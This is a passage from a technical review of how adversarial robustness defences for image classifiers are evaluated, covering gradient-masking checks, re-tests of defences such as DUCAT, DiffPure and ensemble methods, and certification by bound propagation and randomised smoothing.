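Random components or flat confidence scores can defeat gradient-free attacks too. For models that round their scores, Carlini and colleagues recommend an attack that needs only the predicted label. Such attacks are slow, and a black-box attack may need more than 100,000 queries per image.

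### Transfer from a similar model

Adversarial examples for one model often fool another, so the tester can attack a second model whose gradients aren't masked and try the images on the defended model. Carlini and colleagues recommend a second model as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data, such as the same network without the defence. An adversarially trained network or a group of several models can also work well. Images transfer better when the second model is highly confident in the wrong class, so the attack should aim for high confidence.

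If adversarial images made on another model fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues showed this for defensive distillation, using images made on a model trained to imitate the defended network.

A failed transfer attack proves very little, because the two models may have different weaknesses. The denoising defence that Uesato and colleagues tested on ImageNet cleans each image with a neural network before classifying it. It won a competition that included more than 100 black-box attacks, and images made for the undefended classifier barely lowered the defended model's accuracy. But ordinary PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together reduced accuracy to zero, so the defence had not masked its gradients. The earlier testers' attacks had failed because they targeted the wrong model.

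Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the defended model with its protective parts removed. If the stripped model still looks robust, some part that was never meant to provide security is probably interfering with the attack. For a randomised defence, the equivalent test is to fix the random numbers. If the attack still fails, it is faulty, and the tester should repair it before turning the randomness back on.

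### Plotting the loss surface

A plot of the loss around an image may reveal why an attack got stuck. The tester chooses two directions, usually the one the attack took and one other, and computes the loss at every point of a grid:

$$L(x+a\,v_1+b\,v_2,\ y)$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the directions, and a and b are the distances along them. A flat surface gives the attack no slope to follow, and a jagged one sends it in a new direction at every step. Evaluating a grid of 101 by 101 points takes about 10,000 forward passes through the network but doesn't require computing gradients.

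Such a plot covers two directions out of 3,072, and its appearance depends on the grid spacing. In the rounding example, a grid with points 0.1 apart would show a smooth slope, because the rounded and unrounded scores agree at those points. A much finer grid would show the steps. So a tester should plot the surface at several scales and not treat a smooth plot as evidence that the gradient is useful.

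*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on random image filters, uses a numerical check instead. It compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss over three short distances in each of ten random directions per image. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, so they had neither vanished nor exploded, and the mismatches were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper concludes that the gradients are "informative, non-masked".

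That conclusion is too strong. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for this network, contains about 150,000 numbers. A gradient of length 1.67 therefore has a slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. If the reported mismatches are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slopes. If they are relative, the gradients are accurate close to each image, but they may still lead the attack to a small peak in the loss where there is no adversarial example.

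### Planting an adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on a model that is known to be weak or deliberately broken. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues turned this advice into the binarization test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The test alters the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the original attack finds one.

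For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random points well within the limit ε, and one point at a corner of the permitted region.
2. Pass all of them, and the clean image, through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the clean image and the inner points, and one for the corner point. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
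4. Rescale the new layer so that its outputs have about the same range as the original ones, and move its decision boundary very close to the corner point.
5. Run the original attack from the clean image and record whether it reaches the second class.
6. Try a few hundred random points as a comparison.

An attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. The new model keeps nearly all of the defended network, so an attack that can't find the planted example is unlikely to be reliable on the original.

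The test is too easy if the new class covers a region large enough for random points to find, since any attack will then pass, and too hard if the region is so small that even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack passes only if it then does much better than random points. They compared PGD, Auto-PGD and FAB on one defence, whose accuracy under these attacks was 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7% respectively. As they made the test harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, correctly showing that FAB was the best attack.

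Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted point must get past the detector. This isn't enough alone, because the detector may reject almost nothing on the new two-class problem, in which case an attack that ignores the detector would pass. In the inverted version, the detector must reject the planted point, and the attack has to find it. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

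Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences and flagged eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, so the test mostly confirmed what was known. The other two are more impressive:

- A training method from 2021 had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and accuracy fell to 1% or less.
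- A detector had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, but its attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack scored 0.99 and cut accuracy to below 12%.

The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In the evaluation of the EMPIR defence, the attack worked, but the testers had aimed it away from the network's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the network had already misclassified. The test could not reveal this bug because the new two-class model makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy because random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points.

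Four of the improved attacks broke their defences and still failed the test. An attack with a low score can therefore still be useful, though a better one may exist. The experiments on all thirteen defences took about 2,500 hours of computing on GPUs.

CCAT was not among them. Its reject option depends on confidence from the last layer. The test replaces that layer, so a tester would also have to design a new rejection rule for the altered model.

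### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, defines six indicators of faults in an attack's search for adversarial examples and suggests a fix for each. The binarization test, by contrast, checks only whether the attack succeeds.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use BPDA |
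| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradients |
| Silent success | The search finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
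| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the objective |

The tester checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since a problem there would make that run a waste of time. The next three come from the attack's record. The last one matters if the attack still fails and no other indicator has been triggered.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. Against two defences, the fault had caused the original attack to discard adversarial examples for 23% and 33% of the images.

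Pintor and colleagues examined seven defences and found that every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator of attack failure. Two sound evaluations that served as controls triggered none. The original attacks had left the defences with accuracies between 32% and 95%. After the researchers repaired the attacks, no defence kept more than 9%. The results are less of an independent test than they seem, because the researchers already knew that most of these evaluations were wrong and used the same models to set the indicators' thresholds.

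They then ran two versions of Auto-PGD on six well-known robust networks, including CCAT. All six triggered the last indicator. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images for CCAT and on two to five of them for each of the other networks. Under the normal limit of 8/255, CCAT kept 90% accuracy.

That 90% is roughly CCAT's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attacks barely lowered it. The attack by Stutz and colleagues had shown that adversarial examples existed, but two standard attacks missed nearly all of them. Both used objectives that don't suit CCAT, so their failure doesn't count against its designers' own attack. But CCAT has now shown three of the five signs of masking, each under at least one attack.

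Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too harsh for the other five. A search with no distance limit can reach a flat region far from the image that a search within 8/255 would never enter. For adversarially trained networks, Melis and colleagues found that Square Attack added nothing to the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that those attacks worked within the limit.

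AUTO-ART, a tool Talluri released in 2026, automates this kind of screening by looking for masking before it runs any computationally demanding attack. It combines FOSC, the convergence measure that Li and colleagues used on TRADES, with an index of how well a network separates the classes internally. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients, so about one in twelve was a false alarm. The figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the tool missed. FOSC is also zero when the gradient has vanished, and researchers have validated the index only on convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

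### A defence that passes the checklist

Many researchers have treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence does not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample.

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals. During adversarial training, the network learns how much noise to add. The defence's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues attacked it with ordinary PGD and then with PGD that averaged the gradient over random draws of the noise. They used 25 draws for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and 5 for a transformer on all 1,000. The table shows accuracy under ten steps of PGD with five restarts when the noise is in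 the weights.

| Network and limit | No noise | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Transformer, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Transformer, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to increase robustness by up to ten points, but when the attack used averaged gradients, the noise slightly reduced it. The networks still kept substantial accuracy, which came from adversarial training.

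The checklist missed this because it mostly compares attacks with one another, and the noise weakened all of them. On the ResNet-50 at 4/255, accuracy was 71.2% under the single-step attack and 60.6% under PGD. Both figures were too high, but PGD was still the stronger attack, as expected. The noisy gradient also pointed roughly the right way, which is enough for an attack to succeed when the perturbation limit is large. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but they accept that even the longer list may miss some kinds of masking. Athalye and colleagues gave the same warning about the original five signs.

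### What the checks can prove

The strongest evidence against an attack is an altered image that it missed, even though the image fools the model and stays within the limit. Single-step attacks, random sampling, gradient-free attacks, attacks transferred from another model and runs at a smaller limit can all find one. Such an image proves that the attack failed, but the cause could be a poor step size rather than gradient masking. To establish masking, the tester also has to rule out bad settings or show that the gradient is zero, unstable or misleading where the search got stuck.

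No combination of these checks can prove that masking is absent. Suppose someone adds a rule to an adversarially trained network. The rule computes a cryptographic hash of the pixel values, a number that changes unpredictably when any pixel changes, and gives a wrong label if the hash begins with 60 zero bits. About one image in 10¹⁸ triggers the rule. But a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, so a vast number of them almost certainly trigger it, and the network's true robust accuracy is zero. The rule has no useful gradient, and the network would still pass every check in this section. This example is artificial, but the checks can't exclude less artificial versions of the same problem.

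| Check | Cost | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack against PGD | One extra gradient per image | PGD got stuck or has poor settings | Both attacks may fail together |
| Several limits | One attack run per limit | The attack missed changes it had already found | It may miss examples at every limit |
| Unlimited changes | One run on a few images | The search gets stuck somewhere | It may still fail within the real limit |
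| Random sampling | 100,000 or more passes per image | Gradients missed an adversarial example | Almost everything |
| Gradient-free attack | Thousands of passes per image, sometimes over 100,000 | Gradients missed an adversarial example | Noise or flat scores may defeat both attacks |
| Transfer | A second model and an attack on it | The direct attack missed an adversarial example | The models may have different weaknesses |
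| Loss plots and gradient checks | From dozens to thousands of passes per image | The gradient is flat, jagged or wrong there | Other directions, distances and images |
| Binarization test | About 1,000 passes, a small training run and one attack per image | The attack cannot find a planted example | Mistakes in how the tester uses the attack |
| Six indicators | Little beyond the attack itself | A particular fault in the search | Faults outside the list |
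| Averaged gradients | The attack's cost times the number of draws | Randomness was hiding adversarial examples | Masking with other causes |

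## Recent defences tested again

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers re-tested four kinds of defence that had scored well against strong attacks. Better attacks lowered the measured accuracy of all four. The original tests had overestimated robustness for different reasons, and in the first case below the gradients did not cause the error.

### Dummy classes

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the requirement that a network give an attacked image the same label as the original. They found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled networks trained with any of four versions of adversarial training, and concluded that the requirement is too strict.

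The DUCAT defence gives the network a second "dummy" output for every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. Late in training, the target for a clean picture of a cat becomes 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat", and the target for an attacked picture of a cat becomes 1 for "dummy cat". In use, the system counts every dummy label as its real class, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

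A ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training scored 82.9% on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Adding dummy classes raised these figures to 88.8% and 58.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack also fell steadily as the limit grew, from 74.7% at 2/255 to 6.7% at 32/255, so this check showed no sign of masking.

The weak point was Wang and colleagues' threat model, which let the attacker see the weights and all 20 outputs, but not which dummy class belongs to which real class, because the conversion runs outside the network. This gives the attacker less information than the usual white-box assumption does. The mapping would also be easy to discover, because the training targets should usually make "dummy cat" the second-highest output for a clean image of a cat.

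Suppose an attacked image has a logit of 2 for its true class y, 5 for the dummy partner y′ and 3 for the best of the other classes. The usual margin and the correct one are

$$\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y=5-2=3,\qquad \max_{i\notin\{y,y'\}}z_i-\max(z_y,z_{y'})=3-5=-2$$

The first is positive, so a standard attack treats the image as misclassified and stops. But the system converts the dummy label to the right answer. Continuing with the same objective wouldn't help, because it would push the dummy logit even higher.

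Yu and colleagues corrected the objective in their attack, DAWA. With z̃ for the logits divided by the gap between the two highest, which prevents saturation, they maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,y'),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y-z_{y'})}}$$

The weight α shifts the effort towards whichever of the two safe outputs is currently higher, and c sets how sharply it shifts. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three versions of adversarial training.

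| Training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA, 100 steps | Dummy classes, DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The often-quoted fall from 58.61% to 29.52% is thus for standard adversarial training with dummy classes. The 58.61% is the average of three training runs in the original paper, and the 29.52% comes from the longer DAWA attack, which also targets particular wrong classes. In a figure caption, Yu and colleagues give different numbers for the same defence, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 35.60% and 26.42% under the two DAWA attacks. They don't explain the difference, which may come from a separately trained copy. In both sets, the DAWA results are well below the 46.74% that the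 same training achieves without dummy classes, so the extra classes seem to have made the network less robust.

This is a different fault from gradient masking. DAWA uses gradients from the same network that AutoAttack used, with no averaging or smooth substitute, and it overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The earlier attacks had effectively optimized the wrong objective. Many checks for masking would miss this mistake. The binarization test, for example, removes the dummy classes along with the last layer, so an attack with the wrong objective might well pass it.

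### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. As a defence, it first mixes the input x with random noise ε,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller α means more noise. It then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is supposed to drown the attacker's small changes but leave the object recognisable. The best-known version, DiffPure, dates from 2022. A variant called GDMP also steers each denoising step towards the input image.

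An attacker of a diffusion-based purification defence has to deal with randomness and with a long chain of computation whose gradient takes more memory than most machines have. Early tests therefore used approximations such as BPDA, which replaces steps that are hard to differentiate with smooth ones. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found much lower accuracy under an attack based on the full gradient. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 81.5% under BPDA to 46.8%, and GDMP's fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

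*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers and finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, as BPDA's simplest stand-in assumes. Diffusion models change even clean images considerably, so the same stand-in gives poor gradients. *ADBM* (2024) describes the usual solution, checkpointing, in which the attacker stores little during the forward pass and recomputes each step when it is needed for the gradient. This saves memory but requires more computation.

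*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that moderately long diffusion gives better robust accuracy than short diffusion, and attributes this to gradients being easier to compute when diffusion is short. If that explanation is right, at least part of the apparent benefit of longer diffusion came from the attack getting worse.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that even the checkpointing code in earlier attacks contained errors. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. Rounding could make the backward pass call the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. No earlier code included the gradient through the steering in defences such as GDMP. Correcting the gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy under one existing attack from 33.8% to 15.6%.

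These figures also depend on how the tester scores a randomised defence. Suppose a purified image gets the wrong label 5% of the time. It will usually pass a single trial or a majority vote over ten trials, but if any error in ten trials counts as a failure, it will fail about 40% of the time. Kassis and colleagues reported both the majority vote and this strict score, using 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

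| Defence | Clean images, majority vote | BPDA, majority vote | Corrected gradients, majority vote | Corrected gradients, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 72.3% | 39.5% | 17.2% |
| GDMP | 92.2% | 53.5% | 16.8% | 7.0% |

The strict score is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting an image, as a spammer can. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that a single trial understates this risk. But the strict score is severe, because the test checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first error, which gives the defence up to 1,000 chances to fail. The majority vote better shows whether an attack reliably changes the answer.

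The two teams disagree about the attack. The DiffHammer researchers argue that averaging the gradient over all random draws steers the search in the wrong direction, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues ran this attack with corrected gradients. It beat the plain attack by only 3 images out of 256 on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP, where it left 25.4% accuracy and the plain attack left 16.8%. This suggests that the errors in the code mattered more than the averaging.

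The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. MimicDiffusion reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but the earlier attack left out the gradient of the steering, so it had no useful information about how the input affected the output. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote and 2.7% by the strict score, here with 128 purifications instead of ten.

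Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. It also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier to 0.8%. The attack limits changes by perceived similarity rather than L-infinity distance, so these results don't replace the 39.5% in the table.

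DiffPure's remaining accuracy may depend largely on the attacker not knowing the random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows them and concludes that these defences mostly evade effective attacks and do little to remove the harmful changes. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one, so the result explains the robustness but does not refute it.

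Some newer purifiers optimise the image iteratively. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) moves the image towards a blend of what the denoiser produces at low and high noise levels. One version also uses a learned model of what adversarial changes look like. Under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, this version kept 90.1% accuracy on 64 images, while a form of DiffPure fell to zero.

Their L-infinity results are harder to judge. The basic version of TARO kept 88.3% accuracy when the attack approximated the gradient in one step, but 71.1% when AutoAttack differentiated through the whole process, so the first figure was probably too high. The version with the learned model did not drop, scoring 86.9% and 87.5% in the same two tests. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison kept 66%, so this would be a large advance. But the full-gradient test used only 128 images, so its results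 are uncertain by about six points either way. Lee and Kim had also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaged gradients against diffusion purifiers. Running that PGD attack through the whole optimisation would be a more convincing test.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores:

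1. For each layer, subtract its highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the third-highest remaining score for each class as its final score.

An attacker who fools one layer completely therefore gains little. The designers reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for their best versions without adversarial training. They also noted that attacks on the defended network produce changes people can interpret, such as features of the target class, and presented this as a side effect of robustness.

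Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the released code to train their own copies of the defence, which scored 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. Two findings gave them reason to doubt these scores. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random numbers. The original attack also passed the binarization test on only 60% of images, when 95% is required.

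They then improved the attack in stages. Their most effective change was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that version, and feed the resulting images to the real defence. CrossMax probably hinders a direct attack because a small change in the image can alter which layer supplies the third-highest score.

| Attack, with each change added to the previous ones | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
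|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps (separate attack) | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a version of Auto-PGD broke it. All the tests used 100 images per dataset. The defence had little robustness, but attacking it took a lot of computation. The final attack used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws each, or as many as 40,000 gradients per image.

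The first version of this re-evaluation needed correcting. Four of the seven researchers published it as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, and it reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded the limit of 8/255. The code ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The largest change from the original grew from 8/255 in the first round to about 15.8/255 in the second and 23.6/255 in the third, and could reach 160/255.

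An attack that exceeds its limit can make a model look less robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table above comes from the corrected version. They now save the altered images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the defence. Any evaluation would benefit from this precaution.

Fort also ran an attack within the limit on a stronger version of the defence and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is above the 13.6% Zhang and colleagues found for a weaker version, but less than half the original 48%, so both sides now agree that the original figure was too high.

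Fort also questioned what should count as an error. At a lecture, Fort showed two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes. The audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, "road" for an image of a house and "mountain" for an image of a sea. If a permitted change alters what people see, the original label is no longer a fair standard. But two images and a restricted choice of answers can't account for a drop of more than 30 points, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes were interpretable. ME-Net had also produced interpretable changes without being very robust.

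### Compression and the random-gradient control

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include an attacker's changes. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks that compress and rebuild a picture before it reaches an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Some of these networks are designed to stay close to the original pixel values, while others are designed for realism and invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. CRDR has an adjustable level of realism, and Hyperprior has no realism objective.

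Hyperprior at first looked very robust. After 400 iterations of white-box PGD at 16/255, accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 77.8%. To test whether the attack was working at all, Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and reran the attack. If a gradient contains useful information, an attack that follows it should do much better than one that follows noise. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 images after 400 iterations.

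| Defence and gradient | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, its own gradient | 79.2% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 77.8% |
| Hyperprior, random vector | 79.2% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 76.6% |
| CRDR, low realism, its own gradient | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, high realism, its own gradient | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Hyperprior's own gradient helped the attacker no more than noise did. Räber and colleagues then trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient instead. Ten iterations of this attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and to 0.02% at 8/255. Even an attack that ignored the defence and targeted only the classifier reduced accuracy to 48.8% at 4/255.

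The control takes little work and applies to almost any gradient attack, but it detects only nearly useless gradients. An attack that uses a partly correct gradient will outperform noise but may still miss many adversarial examples, as happened with the noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues attacked.

Räber and colleagues judge the robustness of high-realism CRDR to be real. Attacks using its true gradient worked better than attacks using substitutes, the reverse of the result for Hyperprior. After ten iterations at 4/255, accuracy was 35.9% with the true gradient, 47.6% with the gradient of an imitation network and 56.4% when the attack treated compression as leaving the image unchanged. Accuracy also fell almost to zero at larger perturbation limits. More realism did not make the loss surface rougher, which suggests that the high-realism setting's advantage over the low-realism one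 does not come from extra masking.

There are several reasons for doubt, though. CRDR scores 34.5% at 4/255 in the paper's main comparison, which uses only ten iterations, but 19.2% under the longer attack in the table. An adversarially trained network scored 33.2% in another of the paper's comparisons, and longer attacks usually lower such networks' scores only slightly. The loss surface was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone at both levels of realism, so some masking may affect both settings. The failure of the substitute gradients is also weak evidence, because a network that invents detail is hard to imitate and changes the image considerably.

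Part of the advantage of high-realism CRDR comes from its better accuracy on clean images, 62.0% against 46.1% for the low-realism setting. Under attack at 4/255 it keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, which leaves it at 19.2%, while the low setting keeps 17%, so realism seems to make this attack harder. But when Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of robust classifiers from RobustBench, accuracy fell for every one they tested. If CRDR reliably removed adversarial changes, it would probably have helped at least some of them. The 19.2% is best read as an upper bound, since the study did not include a strong gradient-free attack on this defence.

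### What the four cases have in common

Each attack that exposed a weakness accounted for a part of the defence that earlier attacks had ignored or handled badly: the conversion of labels in DUCAT, the steering in MimicDiffusion, the CrossMax rule in the ensemble and the compression step in Hyperprior. These attacks relied mostly on known techniques, but the techniques were not interchangeable. Averaging gradients would not have helped against DUCAT, which has no randomness, and a new objective would not have supplied MimicDiffusion's missing gradient.

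The amount of computation an attack used was a poor guide to robustness. DAWA did far better with 100 steps than AutoAttack did with 4,900, and Hyperprior withstood 400 iterations with its own gradient but only a handful with a better one. Breaking the ensemble took tens of thousands of gradients per image, yet its measured accuracy ended up lower than DUCAT's.

The defences also differ in how much robustness may be left. DUCAT's remaining 29.5% probably comes from the adversarial training it builds on. DiffPure's 39.5% seems to depend on randomness and majority voting. The published attacks do not show how much robustness remains in high-realism CRDR and the newest diffusion purifiers.

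## What would show that the robustness is real

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so showing that a network has any robustness takes other evidence. The strongest evidence is a certificate, a proof that no adversarial example exists for a given input. Most networks that researchers regard as robust have no certificate, and the evidence for their robustness is a long record of failed attacks. A designer could also accept that adversarial examples exist and prove that finding them would take more computation than any attacker has, as cryptographers do for encryption.

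### Bound propagation

Bound propagation follows the whole permitted region through the network at once. The tester writes each input number as a range with centre c and half-width r, where r starts at ε, and works out the range of every value in the next layer. For a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds constants b, the new centre and half-width are

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, and the tester does the same to both ends of each range. If the true class's logit must exceed every other logit at the last layer, the tester has certified the input.

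For the earlier classifier with score 2a − b, at the point (0.5, 0.7) with ε = 0.04, the centre of the score is 0.3 and its half-width is 2 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12. The score therefore stays between 0.18 and 0.42, so no permitted change makes it negative. The method also works on the version that rounds its inputs. Every a from 0.46 to 0.54 rounds to 0.5 and every b from 0.66 to 0.74 rounds to 0.7, so the score is always 0.3. The calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect its result.

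The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose one layer computes a + b twice, and the next subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1. The result is always 0.1, but bound propagation treats the two copies as independent, each between 1.12 and 1.28, and gives a range of −0.06 to 0.26. It cannot certify the point even though no adversarial example exists, so a failed certificate, like a failed attack, doesn't settle whether the model is robust.

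This effect compounds over many layers. After ordinary training, the final ranges are usually too wide to certify anything, so designers include the bounds in the training loss, which lowers accuracy. More precise methods describe each value by linear functions of the input, which would show that the two copies of a + b always cancel, but they need more computation.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing suits larger networks because it needs only their outputs. From an existing classifier f, it builds a new classifier g that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every change whose L2 size is below

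$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.25 and f predicts the top class for 97.7% of noisy copies, the other classes share the remaining 2.3%. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2 and −2, so R = 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

The formula works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the copies that f gets wrong lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In this example, the boundary is two standard deviations (0.5) from the original image. After a shift of 0.25, the changed image is one standard deviation from the boundary, and f still classifies 84% of the copies correctly. The share falls to half only when the shift reaches 0.5.

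The certificate covers g, not f, and it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because the tester has to estimate p_A from a sample. Even if f gives the same class on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993. This caps R at 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

Smoothing suits L2 limits better than L-infinity limits. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 size of up to 1.74. To cover all of them with noise of σ = 0.5, half the full pixel range, f would have to correctly classify about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

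Croce and colleagues write that defences with random components often only make gradient attacks harder, except for those that offer a concrete guarantee. An unproven random defence and a smoothed classifier may look alike to an attacker, but only the smoothed classifier has a guaranteed lower bound on its robust accuracy.

### A bracket around the true value

A certificate and an attack together give

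$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 gives both figures for one network, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). The table compares this network with the leader of the ranking as of April 2026 and with an ordinary network.

| Network | Clean images | Certified | Under attack |
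|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| Leader of the ranking | 93.68% | no figure | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | no figure | 0.0% |

For the certified network, the gap is 0.4 points, so a better attack could break at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images. The leader's true robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from zero to 73.71%.

A certified network isn't necessarily more robust than other networks. The leader is very probably much more robust than the certified network, which misclassifies over half of unaltered images. The certified network is from 2020, and later training methods have achieved higher certified figures. But anyone who needs a guaranteed figure still has to accept a large loss of accuracy.

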